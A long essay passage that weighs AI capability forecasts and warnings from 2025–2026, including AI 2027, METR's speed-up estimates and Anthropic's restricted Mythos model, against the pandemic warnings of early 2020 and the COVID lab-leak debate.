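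*AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred on most of what its authors could measure, so someone who called it exaggerated in 2025 was partly right. But the exaggeration was moderate, and revenue grew faster than predicted. The scenario had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. A reader who believed the scenario but lengthened every interval by a third would have anticipated the following 18 months better than one who dismissed it as science fiction.

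### Where the charge of hype was right

Company leaders have missed some well-known deadlines. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), an anonymous website, had graded five prominent forecasts by September 2026 and counted only one success, the Olympiad gold medal. The misses included Elon Musk's forecast that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year, and Geoffrey Hinton's prediction about radiologists. One in five is a poor record, but the site picks the "loudest" predictions, which are probably less careful than most.

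The remaining forecast that missed was Dario Amodei's. He said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 percent of code within three to six months, which didn't happen across the industry. According to Anthropic's securities filing of October 2026, its model Claude wrote over 90 percent of the company's code contributions that September, a year after Amodei's deadline. Todd's rule of thumb would have given about the right date for Anthropic, which is not a typical employer of programmers.

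Skeptics have been most accurate about the economy. AI has not yet had a large effect on GDP or employment, and Todd and most other forecasters had predicted that it wouldn't by now. People who predicted an economic transformation or mass unemployment by 2026 exaggerated. Amodei's warning that AI might eliminate half of entry-level office jobs can't be judged yet, because he gave a timeframe of up to five years from May 2025.

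These failures are compatible with the mathematical successes. A company has to buy a system, trust it, connect it to its records and reorganize people's work before productivity changes, but proving a theorem requires none of that. A critic who cited flat productivity figures, even accurately, as evidence that AI couldn't do hard intellectual work would have been wrong. Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they use a benchmark score to forecast next year's GDP.

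### GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

Companies have also warned about specific models they built, and critics have called these warnings marketing. These warnings are harder to judge than forecasts because, at first, the company has nearly all the evidence.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a text in passable prose, but withheld the full version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others. Many researchers thought the announcement was a bid for publicity. OpenAI released larger versions in stages and the full model that November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

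Two computer science graduates had already published their own copy of the full model in August, and no flood of fakes followed, so OpenAI's caution can't explain the lack of misuse. The warning about GPT-2 was therefore a false alarm. OpenAI had been right about the type of danger, since spammers and propagandists did start using later, much better models. It had also said it was unsure about withholding the full model, a precaution that delayed the release by a few months.

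Seven years later, in April 2026, Anthropic held Claude Mythos Preview back from general release. It said the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that maintainers of important systems needed time to fix them, and it gave access to a limited group of organizations. People who already suspected Anthropic of "doom marketing" could point out that describing a model as too dangerous to sell is also an excellent way to advertise it.

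This time, people with no wish to help Anthropic soon supported the warning. Sacks conceded in June that Mythos was at the level of a cyber weapon. In July Anthropic reported that the model, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a proposed American standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Breaking a signature scheme on paper is a different skill from breaking into a computer, but outsiders checked this result.

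The later evidence supports the claim that Mythos had dangerous abilities. Because Anthropic restricted access to the model, nobody can say how much damage it would have done if it had been released to everyone in April. The Y2K repairs left the same uncertainty about how much damage the bug would have done without them.

Anthropic may have been accurate about the danger of Mythos but too generous about its usefulness. Its researchers estimated that the model made them about four times as productive. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers this likely to be an overstatement. It also cites a more direct comparison, in which Mythos made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time, up from 50 percent for the Claude models of 2025.

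Sharp used the GPT-2 episode as a reason to doubt Amodei, who was at OpenAI in 2019. The episode is fair evidence, but it is only one case. A listener who had concluded from it that laboratories always exaggerate the danger of their models would have been wrong about Mythos. A better lesson is that some warnings are easier to check than others. OpenAI feared what strangers might do with fluent text, which nobody could test in advance. Anthropic's warning depended mostly on whether a model could find flaws in software, and a programmer can confirm in an afternoon that a flaw is real.

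### From capability to catastrophe

People who have been right about what AI can do often want credit for their forecasts of disaster as well. The tournament gives some evidence on whether they should get it. Its organizers compared participants' accuracy on settled questions with their estimates of long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. The more accurate forecasters were about as worried about extinction as the less accurate ones. Only a handful of the settled questions were about AI, so the data could have missed a link between accuracy on AI questions and estimates of AI risk.

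A forecast that AI will soon outperform the best human researchers is about ability. Predicting a catastrophe also requires believing that such a system would pursue goals its developers didn't intend, that they would fail to notice or stop it in time, and that it could then do enormous harm in the physical world. A proof about fluid flow is evidence about ability, but it provides hardly any evidence about these other claims.

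Suppose a listener gives a 40 percent chance that AI will outperform the best researchers by 2030, a 30 percent chance that people then lose control of it, and a 50 percent chance that losing control leads to catastrophe. Multiplying the three gives a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. Because of the mathematical results of 2026, the listener then raises the first figure to 80 percent, which doubles the estimate of catastrophe to 12 percent. If another listener agrees about everything except the chance of losing control, which this person puts at 2 percent, their estimate also doubles, from 0.4 to 0.8 percent.

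The news should make both listeners more worried by the same factor, so their estimates still differ by a factor of fifteen. Only evidence about control can narrow that gap. But the premises may not be independent. If AI improves faster, developers have less time to learn how to control it, so the 2 percent might have to rise too.

The survey of December 2024 suggests that fear of AI doesn't depend on expecting rapid progress. As Alexander pointed out, many respondents worried about extinction even though their median forecast was that a famous mathematics problem would stay unsolved for three decades. Researchers had begun expecting faster progress even before the recent results. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that researchers surveyed in 2023 gave even odds of machines outperforming people at every task by 2047, thirteen years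 earlier than in the survey a year before.

### The revised forecasts of November 2026

On November 10, 2026, the *AI 2027* team said its original date now looked about right. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. The term roughly means AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than go without it. The update also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. In August, Kokotajlo, the team's most bullish member, had given only even odds that the superhuman researcher would arrive before 2029.

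Their main reason was a report five days earlier by METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewing staff. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, explains that METR combined the models' results on many tests into one score. Since October 2025 that score had been rising by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times the earlier rate of 15. METR guessed that AI itself had caused around 80 percent of the recent speed-up. Eighty percent of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so Lifland and colleagues concluded that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even in their most aggressive model, the chance of this happening by November had been less than 4 percent.

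The conclusion depends heavily on those two numbers. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the test questions were. At 1.1, the same arithmetic would mean AI made progress only 8 percent faster, far short of an intelligence explosion. METR described the 80 percent as a guess. The public version of the report also omits specific evidence for ruling out a change in computing power as the cause, so readers outside Anthropic have to take that important step on trust.

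Lifland and colleagues said they had written quickly and might have made errors, though they doubted any would change the main conclusion. Their estimates for the arrival of the superhuman researcher ranged from February 2027 to mid-2028, depending on the method.

Heaven, who compared belief in AGI to a conspiracy theory, complained that enthusiasts responded to disappointment by moving their dates later. AI Futures Project has moved its dates both later and earlier. Early in 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI that could replace a company's programmers was late 2029. In April, AI Futures Project brought it forward to mid-2028 in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), writing, "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened their forecasts slightly again in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Forecasters who respond to evidence can still be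 wrong, and a team that moves its forecast by a year or more within three months was probably too confident before or is too confident now.

Some people who share the team's fears thought the team had gone too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent and worried that others were treating superintelligence that year as the default. He also asked why anyone had needed to hear from METR before believing what Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months about their own pace.

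Other replies focused on the people making the forecast. The day after the revision, wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, described asking at a book talk by Paris Marx why opponents of data centers and people who fear extinction have so little to do with each other. The audience laughed. Marx has called the apocalypse a "science fictional storyline" that promotes AI companies' products. The blogger does not accept that the researchers are insincere and puts some of the blame on their manner. Hubinger had mentioned the possible death of everyone as if it were a fun fact, while the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris had mentioned a roughly 20 percent chance of disaster within a year among so many dry qualifications that it was easy to miss. Their manner may well explain why people don't listen, but the blogger explicitly leaves open whether people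 should.

Klainerman had already made a more substantial case against the forecast in October. He accepts that many of AI's mathematical results are correct but denies that they show AI can improve itself without people. Existing systems can rewrite parts of their own software, but they do so to pursue goals that people set. He compares the effort to build self-improving AI to chemists' attempts to create life. Chemists can make many of a cell's components, but after seventy years they still can't get them to sustain one another. He also asks what goal an AI could have optimized that would have led it to invent calculus. He considers forecasts of imminent extinction irresponsible.

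METR's numbers are less of a challenge to Klainerman's view than they might seem, because most of the tests have a clear goal and a verifiable result, and he expects AI to excel at such tasks. The analogy with chemistry is weaker, because AI researchers don't have to start from nothing, and a company could make much faster progress with AI that still needs people for the rarest ideas. But Klainerman also predicts that, for the foreseeable future, humans will still make the major improvements in AI that require new ideas. If Lifland and colleagues are right, that will be false by the end of 2027.

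## The pandemic warnings of early 2020

Readers can compare the warnings about COVID in early 2020 with what happened, which they cannot yet do with forecasts of an AI catastrophe. Because newspapers and health agencies dated their statements, readers can also see what people knew when they gave or dismissed a warning.

### A rumor about SARS

On December 30, 2019, Li Wenliang, an eye doctor in Wuhan, China, told a private chat group of former classmates that there were seven confirmed cases of SARS at a local seafood market. SARS is a coronavirus disease that killed 774 people after it appeared in 2002. About an hour later, Li added that tests had confirmed a coronavirus but had not yet identified its exact type. He asked the group to alert their families and keep the message to themselves.

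Screenshots of Li's messages got out anyway, and on January 3 the police had him sign a letter of reprimand for "making false comments" that had "severely disturbed the social order", according to the Library of Congress' *FALQs* (2020). In the letter, the police asked whether he could stop what they called illegal behavior, and he answered "I can", as translated in Air University's *Wuhan Public Security Bureau Warning Letter to Dr. Li Wenliang*.

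Li's message contained a mistake, since the virus turned out to be a new relative of the SARS virus. But Chinese law forbids *intentionally* disturbing public order by spreading rumors. The Library of Congress cites a Chinese law professor who argued that an inexact early alert to classmates was not a rumor, and that Li did not intend to spread one. The important part was true, and the police could have checked it. On the day Li wrote, Wuhan's disease control center had sent the city's hospitals an urgent notice about an unexplained pneumonia.

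Luo Yijun, the deputy head of Taiwan's disease control agency, came across Li's warning online on December 31. Luo looked into it, found it credible and started precautions, without needing to know whether the disease was SARS.

On February 4 China's Supreme People's Court said it might have been fortunate if the public had believed the "rumors" and started wearing masks. Li died of COVID three days later, aged 34. The Wuhan police apologized and withdrew the letter on March 19 (Sixth Tone, *Wuhan Police Apologize for Punishing Coronavirus Whistleblower*, 2020). A police reprimand is far more than a label, so if other doctors in Wuhan kept quiet, the threat of punishment probably mattered more than the word "rumor".

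### "The risk is trivial"

Experts outside China disagreed early on about how much they could assume about the new virus. In January, a Hong Kong professor who had helped identify the SARS virus told the *New York Times* that "we can assume" the new virus did not spread very easily. The virologist Vincent Racaniello read this quote on a January 12 podcast and replied, "I don't know why you should assume that yet", according to the Columbia Journalism Review. By January 22, officials were saying that sustained spread between people was possible, though the symptoms seemed milder than those of SARS.

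Two days later William Schaffner, a professor of preventive medicine at Vanderbilt University, said in KFF Health News' *Something Far Deadlier Than The Wuhan Virus Lurks Near You* that the virus would be "a blip on the horizon in comparison" with influenza, and that "the risk is trivial."

Schaffner had some grounds for calm. Flu had killed 6,600 Americans that winter, and only two people in the United States were known to have the new virus. SARS had infected eight Americans, and MERS, another coronavirus disease, had infected two. All ten survived. Someone judging by those outbreaks would have thought an American disaster unlikely. But the same article reported that each patient seemed to infect about two others, and that people had no antibodies, vaccine or treatment. If each patient infects two more, ten rounds of infection turn one case into about a thousand. Comparing deaths so far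 could not support a forecast that the virus would be a blip.

Schaffner's remark spread widely. Axios (2020) quoted it under the headline "Why we panic about the coronavirus, but not the flu", and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) ran an updated version of the original article. City Journal, a conservative magazine, made its own comparison with flu in early February. Meanwhile, the reported figures grew quickly.

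| Date in 2020 | Reported cases | Reported deaths | Article that gave the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 24 | over 800 | 26 | KFF Health News |
| January 29 | almost 4,700 | 106 | Axios |
| January 30 | over 7,000 | over 170 | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| February 1 | almost 12,000 | 259 | City Journal |

Reported cases rose almost ninefold in the first six days. Some of that increase came from testing that detected more of the existing infections, since British researchers had already estimated 4,000 infections on January 24. Still, the Inquirer's version updated the figures and reported that the World Health Organization (WHO) had declared an international emergency, but left "the risk is trivial" unchanged. A reader who saw the remark in several places might also have mistaken one reassurance for several, as in Kuran and Sunstein's informational cascade.

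City Journal pointed out that the virus was much less lethal than SARS or MERS, but the number of deaths also depends on how many people catch a disease. SARS killed about one patient in ten and infected only 8,000 people. A virus that kills one in a hundred and infects 100 million people kills a million.

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci made a broader case against the flu comparison that March, in Defense One's *It Wasn't Just Trump Who Got It Wrong* (2020). She argued that by January 29 Chinese scientists had published evidence of mild and even symptomless cases, so checking travelers for fever would not contain the virus as it had contained SARS. China had closed off Wuhan, a city of about 10 million people. The disease caused severe pneumonia, and hospitals have few spare intensive care beds, so a second epidemic on top of the flu season could fill the hospitals and also lead to the deaths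 of people who had heart attacks or car accidents. These facts were all public at the time, although it was easier in March to see which ones had mattered.

Tufekci blamed much of the mainstream press for reassuring the public through most of February. Her examples include a *Washington Post* headline, "Get a Grippe, America", and a *New York Times* opinion piece that warned of a "pandemic panic". Other critics collected similar items, such as a tweet from Vox on January 31: "Is this going to be a deadly pandemic? No."

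The Bulwark's *The Media Is Not the Problem with COVID-19* replied that such collections were cherry-picked. On January 30 the *Post* had published a piece by a former head of the CDC headlined "The next pandemic is coming. We're not prepared for it." Three days after its "No", Vox tweeted that the virus was on track to become a pandemic. The Bulwark conceded that the press was unfair to a senator who suggested that the virus might have escaped from a laboratory. Neither Tufekci nor The Bulwark counted articles, so their examples can't show which message most readers saw.

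By late February some conservatives were accusing the press of exaggeration. On February 25 the radio host Rush Limbaugh complained of "Media hype of this thing as a pandemic" and called it an effort to bring down President Trump. The next day Trump said that the virus was "a little bit like the flu". Vinopal (2020) criticized that comparison the same week in *Why it's too early to compare COVID-19 with the flu*. Two months later a column in The Washington Times (2020) still maintained that the virus was not as bad as flu in a bad year. The newspaper has since added a clarification that COVID was associated with 352,004 deaths in 2020, almost seven times as many as flu in the worst season of the previous decade.

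### Fear of sounding alarmist

Some people later said they had held back because of how a warning would sound. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, published one of the better early articles on February 6, urging readers not to scold people for worrying. But The Bulwark quotes her as writing afterwards, "I didn't want to sound alarmist." She had not wanted to get ahead of health officials, and the scientists she relied on were also trying not to sound alarmist. If scientists soften what they tell a journalist, and the journalist softens it again, readers get a much milder warning than the scientists would have given in private.

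In *On "armchair epidemiology"* (2020), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says that a friend emailed him about the virus on February 4. He replied two minutes later that the risk from ordinary flu was much greater, though the virus was worth watching. By late March both of the friend's parents had COVID. Aaronson blamed his failure to warn her on his fear of "the jeers of the enlightened". That can only be part of the explanation, because he also says he had not thought about the subject before her email. A commenter on the post reported more direct pressure. At a faculty lunch in mid-February, the commenter had supported canceling a large physics conference. Several people laughed, and the department head called it "fear-mongering" in front of everyone.

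These recollections come from people who wished they had said more, and people whose worries proved unfounded have less reason to write such posts. But the posts do show the mechanism in real cases. Officials worried about alarming words too. City Journal quotes the head of the WHO saying that the word "pandemic" risked amplifying "unnecessary and unjustified fear and stigma". The WHO first used the word on March 11, when 114 countries had reported cases.

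Aaronson concluded that people should listen more to people whom others sneer at. Another commenter asked how many widely mocked people had been wrong about the virus. That matters because mockery is evidence in a speaker's favor only if accurate speakers are mocked more than inaccurate ones.

### Masks

On February 29 the US Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, tweeted "STOP BUYING MASKS!" He wrote that masks were "NOT effective" in preventing the general public from catching the virus, but that health workers needed them, as quoted in Axios' *Surgeon general defends reversal on face mask policy* (2020). On April 3 the CDC recommended that Americans wear cloth face coverings in public. In July Adams defended the change, saying, "When we learn better, we do better."

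The CDC told NPR, for *Why There Are So Many Different Guidelines For Face Masks* (2020), that studies from February and March had shown that people without symptoms could spread the virus. A mask might stop such people from infecting others even if it did little for the wearer. But Lawrence Gostin, a professor of global health law, told NPR that even on the science available earlier, it had been incorrect to say masks didn't work. Hong Kong had called for masks on January 24 and mainland China on January 31, without any better trial evidence. Jeremy Lim, a public health scholar in Singapore, described the attitude in East Asia after SARS as "better to be safe than to be sorry".

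The WHO had practical reasons for advising the public against masks. Hospitals were short of them, and wearers might feel safe enough to neglect other precautions or infect themselves by touching a contaminated mask. These are all drawbacks of public mask-wearing, and officials could have asked the public to leave masks for nurses without saying that masks were ineffective.

Scott Alexander at first suspected that officials had lied to prevent hoarding, but dropped the idea when he found that the CDC had given the same advice for ten years. In *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020), on his blog Slate Star Codex, he blames the advice on medicine's strict standard of proof. Doctors have so often seen plausible treatments fail in randomized trials that they tend to say "it doesn't work" when they mean that nobody has proved it works. His example is a 2003 joke article about the lack of randomized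 trials showing that parachutes help people who jump out of planes. The standard protects patients from quack cures, but it works badly in an epidemic, when people can catch the disease while they wait for a trial.

### "NOT airborne"

The WHO made a similar mistake about how the virus spreads. On February 7 Junji Cao, a Chinese aerosol scientist, told Lidia Morawska, a colleague in Australia, that the authorities might overlook aerosols, tiny particles that can linger in the air and drift across a room. Cao and Morawska wrote a commentary, but two influential journals rejected it on the grounds that the authorities already knew how the virus spread, according to CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service.

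On March 28 the WHO posted, "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." It said that the virus traveled mainly in droplets too heavy to hang in the air. *Changing views of how COVID spreads*, a timeline from *Nature*, notes that some reports already suggested otherwise. Cao and Morawska gathered 36 specialists, who petitioned the WHO on April 1. Staff replied two weeks later that airborne spread was mainly limited to certain medical procedures, such as putting a breathing tube into a patient.

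On July 9, 2020, the WHO wrote that it could not rule out short-range aerosol transmission in crowded, badly ventilated rooms. It first used the word "airborne" for the virus in December 2021. Soumya Swaminathan, its chief scientist during the pandemic, later called the delay her biggest regret.

Greenhalgh, Ozbilgin and Contandriopoulos (2021), in *Orthodoxy, illusio, and playing the scientific game*, argue that specialists in hospital infection dominated the committees and shut out the chemists and engineers who study aerosols, whose evidence the specialists considered weak. The three had already argued for airborne spread, and they acknowledge that some scientists still disagreed in 2021. Much of the account of the petition also comes from the petitioners. But one can judge the March statement without taking their side, because July's wording, that aerosol spread could not be ruled out,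 would have been accurate in March and given people a reason to open windows.

### Warnings that went too far

Some warnings from the same weeks proved exaggerated. In a video on February 28, the WHO said frequent handwashing was the "most effective way" to prevent the spread of the virus and advised people to clean surfaces regularly. *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health* describes later reviews that found surfaces unlikely to be a major route of infection, because almost all attempts to grow the virus from them had failed. Handwashing takes little effort, but schools and businesses that concentrated on disinfecting tables had fewer resources left for ventilation.

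In early March, a widely shared Twitter thread predicted that American hospitals would run out of beds by about early May. New York's antibody tests later suggested that about 2.5 million people in the state had caught the virus by mid-April, roughly as many as the thread had predicted for the whole country a month later. New York City's hospitals were badly strained but did not collapse, and many beds elsewhere were empty. Lockdowns prevented infections, but they can't explain why a much smaller share of infected people needed a bed than the thread had predicted.

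On March 9, one of Aaronson's commenters reasoned that everyone in the United States would catch the virus and 1 percent would die, which meant about 3 million deaths in 2020. The figure sounded crazy, so the commenter "chickened out" and publicly guessed 30,000. Roughly 352,000 people died of the virus that year, so the original calculation was about nine times too high and the public guess about twelve times too low.

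### Acting on a small probability

Alexander's main argument, published on April 14, 2020, is that the press and the experts failed less at predicting the pandemic than at deciding what to do about an uncertain danger. He thinks the pandemic was very hard to predict. On February 20, superforecasters gave only a 3 percent chance that the world would have more than 200,000 cases a month later, which it did. The stock market had reached a record high eight days before that forecast.

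Journalists who wrote that the virus probably wouldn't be a disaster seldom said how likely a disaster was. Alexander doubts that anyone could have put the chance of a devastating pandemic below 10 percent with Wuhan already locked down, and thinks that a 10 percent chance should have been the headline. Piper wrote in February that a "nightmare pandemic" was unlikely, which proved wrong, but she also said it was possible and rightly advised readers to stock up on food.

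He had noticed the same gap between belief and action in a survey about cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Frequent users of a forum on probability, many of whom had paid to be frozen, put the chance of success at 12 percent, while people with no interest in cryonics put it at 15 percent. The two groups differed mainly in how much they thought a small chance was worth.

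This argument relies on a rule for when a precaution is worth taking. Suppose a danger has probability p of being real and would then cause a loss of L. A precaution would prevent that loss, but would itself involve a loss of C whether or not the danger is real. Doing nothing leads to an average loss of pL, so the precaution is worth taking when pL is greater than C, or equivalently when p is greater than C/L.

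If a precaution costs 1 and prevents a loss of 20, it is worth taking when the chance of that loss is above 1/20, or 5 percent. Suppose 100 possible disasters each have a 10 percent chance of happening. Precautions against all of them cost 100. Ignoring them all costs 200 on average, because about ten will happen and each costs 20. Taking the precautions is better, even though about 90 will prove unnecessary.

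The rule also shows a weakness in Alexander's argument. At 3 percent, ignoring the 100 dangers would lead to a loss of only 60, so with these figures, someone who took the superforecasters' number as the chance of disaster should have done nothing. The superforecasters were predicting a particular count of cases within a month, and the chance of an eventual pandemic must have been higher. But whether to take precautions could depend on whether that chance was 3 or 10 percent, so prediction was still important.

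Different precautions have different thresholds. A household that bought two weeks of extra food in February lost almost nothing, because it could eat the food later. Closing schools does far more harm, so it needs a higher probability to justify it. L includes only the loss that the precaution would prevent. If it would prevent half of a loss of 20, the threshold doubles to 10 percent. The epidemiologist Jennifer Nuzzo used similar reasoning on February 1, when she objected that travel bans usually come too late to help. She took the danger seriously and wanted the country to prepare for it in other ways.

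Someone who calls a warning "alarmist" may mean that it overstates the probability of a danger, which evidence can test. In early 2020, people often used such words to suggest that a danger could be ignored because it was unlikely. But an unlikely danger can still be worth preparing for. In her article, Piper agreed that the worst was unlikely and still advised people to stock up on food. To show that this advice was an overreaction, a critic would have needed to argue that the chance of a pandemic was tiny, that the food cost too much or that having it wouldn't help.

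People who follow the rule will often look foolish afterwards, because critics can point to the 90 unnecessary precautions. In 2014 Tufekci warned about Ebola and quoted a CDC projection of a million cases, but there were about 30,000. Alexander doesn't count this as a failure, because Tufekci had said only that a catastrophe was likely enough to prepare for. But this defense could excuse any false alarm unless the person warning gives probabilities that others can check against the outcomes of many warnings.

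### How far the comparison with AI goes

People who fear AI could answer Lind's headline about a "new Covid panic" by saying that the alarm of early 2020 was justified. Neither the headline nor that answer is much evidence of how likely an AI catastrophe is, because one pandemic can't show how often warnings of other dangers come true.

Epidemiologists also had much more evidence than AI researchers do. SARS, MERS and the 1918 influenza had shown how new viruses spread and kill, whereas no AI system has escaped human control and caused a catastrophe. Within a month of Li's message, scientists had estimated how many people each patient infected. AI researchers can measure how fast their systems improve at mathematics or programming, but not how fast the chance of losing control of them grows. Mistakes also came to light quickly in 2020. The superforecasters' estimate could be checked within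 a month, and Italy's crowded hospitals ended much of the talk about flu by early March. Hubinger's estimate covers the next decade of AI and can't be checked that soon.

The rule about costs and losses applies to AI too, but people disagree about every number in it. Of the two listeners whose estimates of catastrophe doubled after AI's mathematical successes, one ended at 12 percent and the other at 0.8 percent. With a threshold of 5 percent, only the first should support the precaution, and AI has no daily case count to bring their estimates together. The loss is also hard to quantify. If someone treats human extinction as infinitely bad, any probability above zero justifies any cost, and the rule can no longer separate a serious warning from a far-fetched one.

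The two listeners could still agree on cheap precautions. Testing a new model before its release costs far less than halting AI development, and the listener at 0.8 percent should support the test if it costs less than 0.8 percent of the loss it would prevent.

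## The COVID lab-leak hypothesis

Nobody has yet established where the virus that causes COVID came from. Many scientists think it passed from an animal to a person with no laboratory involved, which virologists call natural spillover. The main alternative is that it escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. For most of 2020 and into 2021, scientists, journalists and fact-checkers often called that idea a conspiracy theory. By 2026, American officials were publishing it as fact.

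### A weapon, an engineered virus and an accident

People used "lab leak" for very different claims. Some said a government had built the virus as a weapon and released it on purpose. Others thought researchers had altered a virus for scientific reasons and let it out by mistake. The most modest claim was that a researcher had caught an unaltered virus at work and passed it on.

*Can Science Help Resolve the Controversy* (Casadevall, Weiss and Imperiale, 2021) explains that the researcher in such an accident might have caught the virus from a bat while collecting samples in a cave, or from a sample that colleagues were growing in the laboratory. Either way, the virus would have come from a wild animal. The paper would call the origin natural if a tourist had caught the virus in the same cave, though the two cave infections would differ only in the visitor's reason for being there.

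A laboratory accident, unlike a weapons program, does not require a secret plot. But Casadevall and colleagues are almost certain that if the virus did escape from a laboratory, somebody knows, because researchers would have talked about their work before they had any reason to keep it secret. So the accident theory usually includes a later cover-up, and to that extent it is a conspiracy theory in the minimal sense, though that has no bearing on whether it is true.

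The early rumors were mostly about weapons and genetic engineering. *“Thought I’d Share First” and Other Conspiracy Theory Tweets* (Gerts, Shelley and colleagues, 2021) traces one to January 26, 2020, when a website claimed that China had stolen the virus from Canada and turned it into a weapon. A site with more than 4 million Facebook followers soon reposted the story. On January 31, Indian scientists posted a paper saying that the virus contained fragments resembling HIV. They withdrew it within three days, but a *New York Times* columnist had already shared a post about it with more than 140,000 followers.

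Virologists could test claims that the virus was engineered by looking for signs of engineering in its genes. This test is much less useful for judging whether an unaltered virus escaped from a laboratory by accident. Suppose a virologist gives natural spillover a 60 percent chance, an accident with an unaltered virus 25 percent, and an engineered virus of any kind 15 percent. A genetic study then finds no sign of engineering. The chance of that result is 90 percent if the virus is unaltered, whether or not it passed through a laboratory, and 20 percent if someone engineered it. The virologist should lower the probability of engineering to about 4 percent and raise that of spillover to 68 percent. The probability of an accident with an unaltered virus also rises, from 25 to 28 percent, because engineering has become less likely.

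Some laboratory work is harder to classify, such as growing a virus through many generations in cells or animals, which may change it without anyone editing its genes. Evidence against deliberate editing is weaker evidence against this kind of change.

In the spring of 2020, Anthony Fauci, the head of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, answered journalists' questions about a leak with evidence about the virus's genes. In April he cited a study that found the virus's mutations fitted a jump from an animal to a person. In May he said the evidence leaned "very, very strongly" toward the view that nobody could have engineered the virus. *Did Fauci's private diary entries contradict his public stances* (Tuquero, 2026) describes both as statements against the lab-leak theory. They are good arguments against an engineered virus, but a virus that leaked from a researcher's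 bat sample would also have had natural-looking genes.

### The Lancet letter

In February 2020, 27 public health scientists published a letter in the medical journal *The Lancet* supporting their colleagues in China. They wrote that they "strongly condemn conspiracy theories suggesting that Covid-19 does not have a natural origin" (quoted in Perry, 2021, *The Covid-19 lab leak hypothesis proves it matters what*). Their wording could be taken to cover anything from a stolen bioweapon to a technician's mistake. Perry and the biologist David Bahry both read it as condemning the lab-leak hypothesis in general, although taken literally it doesn't cover an accident with an unaltered virus, which would also have a natural origin.

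The signers published their statement less than two months after Wuhan's hospitals received their first notice of an unexplained pneumonia. No independent investigator had examined the laboratories' records by then. Finding an animal source can take much longer, and scientists needed more than a decade to find the bat ancestor of the SARS virus. If an animal at a market started the pandemic, the signers were right about the origin, but they had no grounds in February 2020 for treating a laboratory accident as something only conspiracy theorists would consider.

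The letter's organizer was Peter Daszak, who led EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit. Bahry (2023) points out in *Rational Discourse on Virology and Pandemics* that he was a funder and close collaborator of the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory most often suspected of a leak. EcoHealth had used some of its grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to study bat coronaviruses with the institute. The letter's signers declared no competing interests. In June 2021 *The Lancet* published an addendum with a fuller statement from Daszak about EcoHealth's work in China.

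A leak from the institute could have ruined Daszak's organization, so he had a reason to reject the idea whether or not it was true. Readers who had known this in 2020 should have given the letter less weight, but his motive was no reason to think that the virus had leaked.

### "Proximal Origin" and its authors' doubts

The next month, the virologist Kristian Andersen and four colleagues published "The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2" in *Nature Medicine*. (SARS-CoV-2 is the virus's scientific name.) They conceded that nobody could yet prove or disprove the other theories of its origin, but added, "we do not believe that any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible." Their reason was that related viruses in nature had the same notable features. This is again a much better argument against engineering than against a lab accident.

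Some of the authors had themselves recently suspected that the virus was engineered. Bahry says that before writing the article, they discussed their suspicions in a discreet conference call with other virologists and the heads of NIH, Fauci's institute and the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity. Tuquero reports that Fauci wrote in a diary, which became public in July 2026, that nine of the 11 scientists on a call on February 1, 2020, believed "deliberate insertion was possible".

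That month *Featured Files* (2026), from Rand Paul's Senate office, also described newly released messages in which the authors were "assigning real odds to a lab origin". Paul, a Republican senator, has for years accused Fauci of lying about the pandemic, so his office's description is not neutral. It also doesn't give the date of each message, and the dates matter a great deal here.

"Possible" can mean a probability of 5 percent or 50 percent. Scientists who suspected engineering on February 1 could have found good reasons to change their minds by March, and it would be unfair to hold their earlier suspicion against them. But if they still thought a laboratory origin had a real chance of being true when the article appeared, they shouldn't have called every laboratory scenario implausible. Even if they had changed their minds completely, it would have been useful for readers to know how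 recently they had been unsure.

Four of the five authors still defend a natural origin. Holmes, Rambaut and colleagues (2025), in *COVID conspiracy theories are making it harder to prevent the next pandemic*, cite the WHO's expert advisers, who also consider a natural origin the best-supported hypothesis. The title still uses the label "conspiracy theories", although those advisers had not ruled out a lab accident.

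### The label in research and on Facebook

Researchers who study misinformation also adopted the label. Gerts and colleagues, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, trained a computer program to find four conspiracy theories in tweets from the first months of the pandemic. Three were about 5G phone masts, Bill Gates and harmful vaccines. The researchers defined the fourth as the claim that people made or engineered the virus *and* that it came out of a laboratory, on purpose or by accident. But elsewhere they describe the same category as theories about the virus being "laboratory-released *or* human-made", which would include the accidental release of a natural virus.

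Two people labelled the same tweets about laboratories and agreed on about 90 percent of them. This shows that they applied similar standards, but they could have agreed as often if the category had included a reasonable hypothesis. They also counted tweets that mentioned a theory only to refute it, reasoning that corrections give a false claim a larger audience.

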